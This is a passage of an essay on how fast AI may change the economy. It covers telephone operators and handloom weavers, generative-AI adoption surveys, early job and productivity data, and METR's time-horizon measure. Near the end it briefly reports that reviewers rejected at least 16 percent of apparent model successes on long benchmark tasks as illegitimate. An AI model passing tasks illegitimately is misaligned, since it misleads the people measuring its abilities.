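The dates above describe whole economies, but an individual worker can lose a job suddenly. Telephone operators in the United States are the best-documented example. Inventors had automatic switching equipment in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last manual switchboards in 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024). Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain the delay much as David explained electricity's. AT&T had arranged nearly everything else around the operators and had to adapt the rest of the business before it could replace them.

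The change to dial telephones took most of a century nationally but was abrupt in any one town, since in smaller cities the telephone company usually switched all its subscribers at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in each city. They then compared census records from 1910 to 1940 in 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up about 2 percent of young women's employment, but turnover was high, so the loss may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15 percent of some age groups.

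The effect on women depended on whether they were already operators. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to track operators even if they changed their names when they married, and compared them with similar women elsewhere. Ten years after a switch, the former operators were less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who would have become operators mostly found other work. Their employment rate did not fall, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Wage records from the period are patchy, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's pay fell significantly.

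The people with the least time to adjust did worst, which supports Korinek on one point. But the evidence also counts against his description of the past, because many of the operators did not have decades to adapt, even though the country did.

Britain's handloom weavers had about twenty years to adapt, but the time helped them very little. By the usual estimates, their number in the cotton trade fell from about 240,000 around 1830 to some 40,000 by 1850. A weaver's children had time to learn another trade, but a weaver of forty-five had few such options. Kishtainy describes weavers in mid-century Manchester working 18 hours a day as their wages collapsed. Steam's small contribution to national growth doesn't reflect this hardship. As Crafts notes, inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and a machine can ruin a trade long before it makes much difference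 to GDP.

The economic historian Robert Allen, whom Kishtainy cites, found that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages began to keep up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, so it can't have been the main cause of the gap until then, and the stagnation has to be attributed to industrialisation as a whole. Even though the transformation was slow, two generations of British workers saw little of the benefit.

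Britain did not use the time to prepare either. England did not make schooling compulsory everywhere until 1880, and Britain did not introduce unemployment insurance until 1911, 142 years after Watt's patent. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and for much of this period the people losing their livelihoods could not vote. Kishtainy argues that governments now have tools for influencing technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. They also already have schools, tax offices and benefit systems, so they might adapt much faster than Victorian Britain did.

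Even then, waiting for the damage to become obvious could have misled people. Roots of Progress quotes an American agricultural census of 1860 on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Railways were partly responsible, because trains carried goods between towns but horses still had to take them to and from the station. A horse breeder looking at those figures would have thought steam was good for business, but the internal combustion engine ended that trade half a century later.

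The phrase "gave societies decades to adapt" fairly describes how slowly national economies changed, but it makes the change sound much easier on people than it was. Fast local shocks have happened before, and young workers have sometimes come through them well. But the slow pace of the national change helped the young women who could no longer become operators. AT&T switched cities over at different times, only one occupation was affected, and other employers were hiring. In cities where the Depression had weakened demand, Feigenbaum and Gross found that job losses tended to outweigh the growth of new jobs. If AI eliminated work in many occupations and most cities within the same few years, far more people would be looking for new jobs at once, and there might be no other occupation to hire them, as typing did for young women then.

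## Is AI being adopted faster than computers and the internet were?

Americans have taken up generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request) faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. About three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 62 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. The internet took about seven years to reach that share. But the 62 percent includes people who use generative AI only rarely. Americans use it during only about 6 percent of their work hours, and a quarter of businesses use AI of any kind.

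### A survey designed for the comparison

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) asked about AI in nearly the same words that the US government had used for computers. In October 1984, the government's Current Population Survey began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Forty years later, the paper's survey defined generative AI, gave examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", followed by a question about use outside the job. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of generative AI and skipped the remaining questions.

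More than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 answered the survey online in August and November 2024. They belonged to a commercial panel, which is not a random sample of the population, so Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to make respondents' education, occupation and other characteristics match those in the government's survey. Weighting can't correct for every difference, and people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. The economists therefore checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that had recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of Pew's respondents in the same age range had used ChatGPT at some point, compared with 29 percent in the later online survey, so the panel probably doesn't exaggerate AI use by much.

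Bick and colleagues then compared the three technologies by years since the first mass-market product. They counted from 1981 for the personal computer, when the IBM PC came out, from 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and from November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT came out. Generative AI had reached 39 percent of adults by its second year. The internet had reached 20 percent at the same point, and the personal computer took three years to reach 20 percent.

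Almost all of the difference between AI and computer adoption came from use outside work, where 34 percent of adults used AI and 5 percent had used a computer. At work the rates were nearly the same, at 27 percent for AI and 25 percent for computers.

Later estimates widened AI's lead. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, put overall use in late 2024 at 45 percent, up from 39 percent in the working paper, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the computer at work as well. That six-point revision equals about half a year's growth, so small differences between the adoption curves are weak evidence of which technology spread faster.

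The differences are no longer small. Generative AI use among adults rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). Over the same period, the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent, according to the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Ten of those twelve points came in the final year, so use at work was not levelling off. AI's lead over the personal computer may be larger than the data show, because the 1984 survey question covered any computer and would have counted a clerk at a mainframe terminal.

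AI is also being adopted faster than the historical trend toward quicker adoption would predict. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extends that trend to 2022 and gets an expected adoption time of around ten years, which varies by about five years depending on the share of people chosen as the threshold. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10 percent of the US population in just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later.

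### Does counting from ChatGPT flatter AI?

Spam filters and translation software used AI long before 2022, and OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to developers in 2020. AI adoption looks slower when counted from any of these. But computers and the internet also existed before the launch dates used for them. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product. This is an odd method, but the dates are defensible. The IBM PC, for instance, was the first computer to sell more than a million units.

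The table shows how much an earlier start changes the intervals.

| Technology | Share of Americans using it | Years from the launch date in the survey work | Years from an earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20 percent in 1984 | 3 (IBM PC, 1981) | 7 (Apple II, 1977) |
| Internet | 60 percent in 2002 | 7 (commercial traffic, 1995) | 19 (first practical use, 1983) |
| Generative AI | 62 percent in 2026 | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 6 (GPT-3, 2020) |

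AI stays ahead in both columns. Generative AI would be as slow as the internet to reach 60 percent only if we counted AI from 2019 and still counted the internet from 1995. That would include years before AI had a mass-market product but leave out the equivalent years for the internet.

The 2022 date is the right starting point for measuring how quickly people adopt a usable product. But governments and schools have known for longer than that that such a product might come, since researchers named the field in 1956.

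Comparisons of adoption speed also depend on the endpoint chosen. In its September Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) called AI's adoption speed unprecedented and compared it with three older technologies. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. The personal computer took about 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two years.

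Only the internet comparison is close to fair, and AI's lead there is by far the smallest. Farms were among the last places in the country to get electricity, because power companies had to run miles of line to reach a handful of customers. They should be compared with the last group of people to take up AI, and nobody knows yet when those people will do so. Buying a home computer in the 1980s was a much bigger step than typing a question into a free website.

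Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe that AI is spreading at record speed, but Bick and colleagues, who are academic and Federal Reserve economists, also found that AI is being adopted faster than computers and the internet were. Anthropic reported that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* gives the same 40 percent for employees who used AI "a few times a year or more", but only 8 percent for those who used it daily.

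### Any use and hours of use

The newest figures also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. A journalist could accurately report either that about half of employees use AI or that five in six don't use it daily. Daily use has doubled since the 2025 figures, while use at least a few times a year has grown by about a third, which suggests that many people who had already tried AI now rely on it more. Daily use is 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and between 8 and 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

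The share of work hours in which people use AI gives a better idea of how much work it affects. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the surveys by Bick and colleagues, reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For a 40-hour week, that is an average of two and a half hours per worker, including those who never use it. Reported time savings came to 2.2 percent of hours, or about 53 minutes a week. Workers estimated the savings themselves, and few people can say accurately how long a task would have taken without AI.

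AI could be assisting a quarter of all work hours in about fifteen years or in a little under six, depending on how those two figures are extended. The longer estimate assumes that the share rises by the same number of percentage points each year, and the shorter one assumes that it grows by the same percentage. Less than two years of data is too little to show which estimate is closer, and therefore whether the change will take "decades" or "a few years".

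Hours of use may also become a worse measure as AI improves. If a programmer spends two minutes giving a task to an AI agent that then works for three hours, a survey of employees' time would record only the two minutes. If much of AI's future work is unattended, such surveys will miss a growing part of it.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the team behind the surveys, examines AI use task by task. Nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupations and reported which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But most of the workers who performed a task used AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and no task had more than 70 percent of its workers using AI. Even computer scientists, 87 percent of whom use AI, differ in which parts of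 the job they use it for.

The historical curves show only how many people used a computer or the internet, not how many hours they spent using it. Bick and colleagues note that early computer use was common among secretaries. A secretary with a word processor may have spent most of the day on it, so computers could have taken up more of the working week in 1984 than AI does now, even though fewer people used them. The surveys establish that AI has gained users faster, but it is still unknown whether its share of working hours has also grown faster.

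### Half of workers, a quarter of businesses

Businesses appear to be well behind their employees in adopting AI. The US Census Bureau's survey shows that 25.0 percent of establishments use AI, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent.

Part of the gap arises because some figures count establishments and others count employees. A plumber with two assistants counts as one establishment, and so does an office with 2,000 staff. Most establishments are small, and small ones use AI less. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to be using it within six months, while growth in use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. Employees are concentrated in larger organisations, which helps explain why 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation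 had integrated AI.

Employees can also adopt AI even if their employer hasn't. An accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT on her own phone counts as a user in a survey of workers, but her manager might truthfully report that the firm doesn't use AI. The choice of respondent can even reverse a ranking. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead.

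Survey wording also makes a large difference to measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", then broadened the question to cover any business function. The old series had reached about 10 percent, according to TechInformed, and the new one averaged about 18 percent by the end of the year. Combining the two would make AI use appear to nearly double in a few weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares that 18 percent of firms with the roughly 41 percent of individuals who used generative AI for work in November.

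The rise from 18 to 25 percent in 2026 came after the change in wording, so it is much better evidence of growth. The share of firms using AI was also 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Firms now expect it to reach 28.2 percent within six months. That figure must include current users, because the earlier prediction was only 22.7 percent, although Lichtenberg's phrase "another 28.2%" makes it sound like an addition to them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports a different survey, in which a net 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. The Census results suggest that firms may be underestimating their future use of AI.

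Business adoption figures matter more than personal ones for estimating how long workers have to adapt, because firms decide whom to hire and how to divide up the work. But the 25 percent includes businesses that use AI only to write advertisements as well as those that have rebuilt their customer service around it.

### The advantage of devices people already own

Chatbots were free to try and worked on equipment people already had, as the early internet largely did. Bick and colleagues suggest that the low cost helps explain AI's lead, and their figures support this. In the original comparison, AI was far ahead outside work, where people had to pay for their own computers, and barely ahead at work, where employers paid.

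Comparisons with household goods especially favor AI because it is cheap to try. In a survey that ended in January 2026, the polling firm Verasight found that 64 percent of American adults had used AI in the previous month. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s. But the count of AI users includes anyone who asked a chatbot for a single recipe that month, whereas a family that bought a television in 1952 had made a large purchase and probably watched it most evenings.

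Owning the device also helps mainly with the first step, getting access. An insurance clerk can open a chatbot on a phone, but someone still has to decide who is responsible when the chatbot makes a mistake.

### What this means for the time left to adapt

Fast adoption removes one of the delays that gave earlier societies time to adapt. It could also shorten the delay between a new capability and its widespread use. An office that wanted a better computer in 1988 had to buy it, but when an AI company improves its chatbot, millions of existing users can have the new version the same day. If a future model could do a large part of an accountant's job, many accountants and their employers would already be signed up with the company selling it. Widespread use might then follow within months, leaving little warning. This is the strongest support the adoption figures give to Korinek's "only a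 few years".

The personal computer is the main reason for caution. A quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, almost the same share as first estimated for AI in 2024, but national productivity did not pick up until about 1996. The same twelve-year delay would put AI's productivity pickup around 2036. AI may not follow the same timetable, however, and its use at work is now well ahead of where computer use was at the same stage.

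Much of the delay with computers came from firms that were slow to reorganise, and some evidence suggests that most have not yet reorganised around AI. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. The second figure may understate the change because it leaves out employees who agreed less strongly. In August, only 26 percent of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

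Using AI is also one way of adapting to it. Equitable Growth reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that they learn by practice. But some workers get much less practice than others. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use it at a rate of 16.8 percent, far below the 61 percent predicted by a common measure of what AI could do in their jobs. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably account for much of that gap, and may protect these jobs for now. Clerical and administrative workers are also heavily represented among the Americans least able to move to other work. If software that satisfied the privacy rules came on the market, a hospital could introduce it quickly, before its secretaries had much practice with AI.

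## Do jobs and productivity figures show faster change than in earlier transitions?

National figures show very little sign of unusually fast change so far. Since ChatGPT came out, the mix of jobs in the United States has changed only slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, and the change had already sped up before ChatGPT. Productivity growth has not clearly risen. The main sign of unusual change is that employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can help with, but economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

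### The mix of jobs

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, made the most direct comparison with earlier technologies. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee published the first version in October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to measure the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. They then compared how much the mix had changed since ChatGPT's release with how much it changed over similar periods after computers and the internet arrived.

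Their measure is a dissimilarity index. The standard version adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, counting falls as positive, and halves the total. Suppose an economy starts with 40 percent clerks, 40 percent carers and 20 percent programmers, and three years later has 36, 42 and 22 percent. The changes of 4, 2 and 2 points add up to 8, so the index is 4 percent, meaning that 4 in every 100 workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

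Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations changed "marginally faster" in the 33 months after ChatGPT than in the earlier periods. The researchers doubt that AI was the main reason, because the faster change began before ChatGPT. They also found that workers were not leaving the occupations most exposed to AI, and that the unemployed were not increasingly coming from them. In its June 2026 update, quoted by Platformer, the Budget Lab likewise concluded that measures of AI usage "show no connection to changes in employment or unemployment". According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Ryan Nunn again found no relationship after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

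The index doesn't detect changes within an occupation. If an employer replaces two junior programmers with one senior programmer, the index registers only the loss of one programming job. If AI transforms programmers' daily work but they keep their jobs, the index doesn't change. Friedman, a blogger, criticizes the whole approach for this reason, arguing that work has changed in ways the tools can't detect. Random error in the survey also pushes the index up, because the index counts every difference as positive. The researchers say their method could miss a small disruption but would clearly show a very large one.

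By the same measure, computers and the internet had also changed the job mix little after three years, and both went on to change it a great deal. A technology that will transform the economy in ten years could look the same at this stage as one that will take forty. AI's early resemblance to computers and the internet is therefore not good evidence that its effects will be gradual, although the Brookings article treats it as a sign that they will be.

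### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for smaller effects in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms employing more than 26 million American workers. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divided these workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

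*Exposure* here means roughly how much of a job AI could help with. The main scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2024), which counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task that would also need extra software counts as half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four exposed and two needing extra software, would score 0.5. The payroll study uses a version of the scores based on ratings by the language model GPT-4.

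Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 left, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. This 19 percent is the study's headline figure. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared.

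Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same calculation, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The first version of the study gave 13 percent, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparing it directly with the new 19 percent would exaggerate the increase.

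Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employers explicitly blamed AI for only 17,375 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), but layoff counts like this one leave out reductions in graduate hiring, which companies can make without an announcement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which distinguishes users handing over a task from users working on it with Claude. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand over tasks. This is consistent with AI replacing junior work, although the classification is based on how one company's customers use its product.

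Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the main figures each month on the Canaries Dashboard. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. A month earlier, ADP Research had put the yearly fall in the exposed jobs at 4.3 percent. The figures vary from month to month, so a smaller fall in one month doesn't mean the decline is ending.

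The dashboard's October update shows that over the past year, employment of young men fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Employment of young women fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. AI can't easily explain a loss that large in the least exposed occupations, so something else must also be reducing young women's employment.

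### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. Fortune (2026) lists higher interest rates, which Google economists proposed, overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Slok, the Apollo economist, blames a job market in which firms are doing little hiring or firing, which is hardest on people looking for a first job. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports national figures consistent with that account. American employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, while unemployment was 4.2 percent.

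Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The gap's persistence is good evidence against interest rates as the cause, since they peaked well before mid-2026, but weaker evidence against remote work, which has also persisted. Lambert and Schindler, whose study the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, found a similar decline in junior hiring and concluded that remote work could explain it.

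The payroll study doesn't attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The firms in the sample are bigger than average, and start-ups are missing because the study follows only firms that existed throughout the period. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the dashboard's notes attribute the earlier part mainly to other causes.

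This gap and the Budget Lab's finding of little change nationally can both be accurate. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had been in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would amount to only about 1.4 percent of total employment. How much the shortfall matters to the young people affected depends on whether they find other work, as most young women did after dial telephones replaced operators.

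### Employment rates, hiring firms and the trouble with "exposure"

The economist Noah Smith, who declined to sign the statement, sees no wave of job losses. He points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that the employment rates of Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, and that the rate for young college graduates is basically unchanged. These figures are strong evidence against mass unemployment among the young but weaker evidence that AI has done them no harm, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a restaurant counts as employed.

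*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

Other research from autumn 2026 is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared that summer's unemployment among recent graduates with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young people, because people were taking longer to find new jobs.

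The results may differ because the studies group people differently. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison puts all recent graduates together, from nurses to programmers, while Kaymak separates occupations by exposure to AI. An effect limited to some occupations would be easy to miss in an average for all graduates. Kaymak's result also supports one part of the payroll study, since fewer openings, rather than more dismissals, would make job searches longer.

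Smith cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more workers than others in the same industry. Other studies of firms found different results. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

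Comparing AI adopters with other firms can be misleading about AI's effect on jobs. A growing company has more money to spend on AI and more reasons to hire, so it may do both without either causing the other. An adopter may also take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs. AI would then appear to increase employment even if the industry as a whole employed fewer people.

Slok's objection applies to nearly all of this research, because most of it depends on deciding which jobs are exposed to AI. Slok (2026) compared five measures of exposure and found that they agree about low-exposure jobs, such as hairdressing and dancing, but disagree about the jobs people worry about most. The scores behind the main Canaries figures reflect what AI could do rather than what people use it for. A study that uses a different measure could therefore classify different workers as threatened.

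That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name the occupations most at risk. It weakens the finding about young workers less, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other measures and the gap remained. If the scores were nearly meaningless, sorting jobs by them should not have produced a consistent gap among young workers and almost none among older ones.

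Slok's own research shows how much the results can still depend on these choices. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) classified 321 occupations by recorded use of Claude. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations, but detected no effect on employment. The payroll study found almost the reverse, in that young people's employment fell behind but base pay changed little. Edlich and Slok's wage effect is largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and absent among top earners, which is surprising if chatbots for office work are responsible.

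### Why productivity may dip before it rises

A technology that was transforming the economy should eventually raise output per worker. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a theory of why official figures may show a fall at first. Companies use labour and money to reorganise around the technology, but statisticians mostly don't count the improved organisation as output.

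A firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year might take ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Output would fall to 90 units and measured productivity would drop by 10 percent, even though the firm had built something valuable. If all 100 workers returned to production the next year and made 115 units, measured productivity would jump by 28 percent, although the firm would be only 15 percent more productive than when it started. The official figures would understate the improvement at first and then overstate it, and a graph of them would look like a J.

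Something similar seems to have happened with computers. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson included the uncounted investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

The J‑curve theory predicts poor productivity figures in the early years, but a disappointing technology would also produce them. Slok acknowledged both possibilities in a note that Ma (2026) reported in February, writing "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not." To tell the two apart, economists need direct evidence that firms are reorganising, and surveys suggest that relatively few have done so.

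### Has the upturn begun?

Brynjolfsson says, in a remark on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard page, that the economy is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", in which the earlier effort starts to become measurable output. Slok disagrees. In July 2026, Rogelberg reported that Slok thinks the expected productivity gains from AI have not arrived and that share prices might have to fall as a result (*Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, 2026).

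Brynjolfsson's own laboratory, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has found only limited support for his view. It tracks twelve signs of "transformation", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it had found no evidence of transformation in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. Growth in total factor productivity, probably the most relevant sign, had not departed from recent levels.

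Even the positive signs are doubtful. One of the two strong ones is the rising share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share was rising long before ChatGPT. Computing equipment's growing share of business equipment is mild evidence, and its recovery also began before ChatGPT, in 2015.

Brynjolfsson's "harvest" of productivity gains would require only a modest, lasting improvement, a much lower standard than explosive growth. But a few years of strong growth in output per hour would not prove him right. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, as they have during the data-centre boom, or when they hold back on hiring while sales keep growing. Total factor productivity is a better test because it accounts for the extra equipment, though it is harder to measure and statisticians often revise it.

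Korinek agrees that the effect isn't visible yet, telling Cole in an interview published in September 2026 that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet." In the accompanying video, he says AI doesn't show up in growth, productivity or unemployment figures, which he finds puzzling given how capable it has become. He suggests that companies are still working out how to use AI and that the output of office work is hard to measure. He also points to investment in AI, which he says has grown 2.5-fold in each of the past two years. That investment reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

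The time workers say they save with AI helps explain why productivity figures don't clearly show its effect. By mid-2026 they reported saving 2.2 percent of their work hours. If all that time had gone into extra output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT came out. Crafts credits computers, software and telecommunications with 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, the period of Solow's paradox. AI could be contributing almost as much now and still be hard to detect in the figures. Its real contribution is probably smaller, because some workers will have overestimated their savings or not used all the saved time for more work.

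### What a quiet start says about the next ten years

The lack of a national effect means that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale, and that better models have not brought visible gains in national productivity within months. Predictions made in 2023 of mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong.

The absence of a clear effect in national figures so far is weak evidence about the next ten years, because both a fast and a slow transformation could begin with several quiet years. Suppose someone thought the two equally likely, and gave a fast transformation a 30 percent chance of showing up in the figures by now and a slow one a 5 percent chance. Seeing no effect should lower their estimate for the fast one from 50 percent to about 42 percent. These numbers are invented, but the adjustment would be large only for someone who had been confident that a fast transformation would already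 be obvious.

Today's figures also mostly reflect the AI systems that firms had time to build into their work, which were often a year or more old. They can't show what firms will do with systems that complete a day's work unattended. But if AI keeps improving and firms keep buying it, and productivity and the job mix are still changing at ordinary rates in 2030, the argument that AI's effects will arrive within years will be much weaker.

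National averages may be slow to reveal a change that starts with a small group, but there are faint signs that the gap has spread to older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds a weaker version of the pattern among workers up to age 34. According to Richardson, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in July 2026 was 2.1 percent lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8 percent higher in the least exposed.

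## What could make AI's economic effects arrive within years?

AI's economic effects could arrive sooner because AI systems are improving and getting cheaper very quickly, can do some of the reorganising that delayed earlier technologies, and may take over AI research itself. This improvement is well documented, but mostly in software. Automating AI research could have a much larger effect. Korinek told Cole that it might bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years", but he was describing what could happen once AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do.

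### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases on how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended.

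The time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The margin of error is 104 to 158 days. An earlier estimate, cited in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. A model would reach tasks that take an expert a working month (about 167 hours) about 16 months later on the newer trend, or 27 months later on the older one. Both are within "a few years", so Korinek's claim depends mainly on whether the growth continues at all.

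There are reasons to think AI progress will slow. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. The post forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Those budgets also can't keep growing at their present rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to about $640 billion a year.

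The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on these tasks as illegitimate. As of October, METR listed several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a time horizon.

Few employers would accept a 50 percent failure rate, so the 80 percent time horizon is more relevant to paid work. It is shorter but has grown at about the same rate. If it were a fifth as long, for example, it would reach any given length about ten months after the 50 percent horizon. Employers' need for reliability would then delay AI's effects by less than a year, at least on tasks like these.

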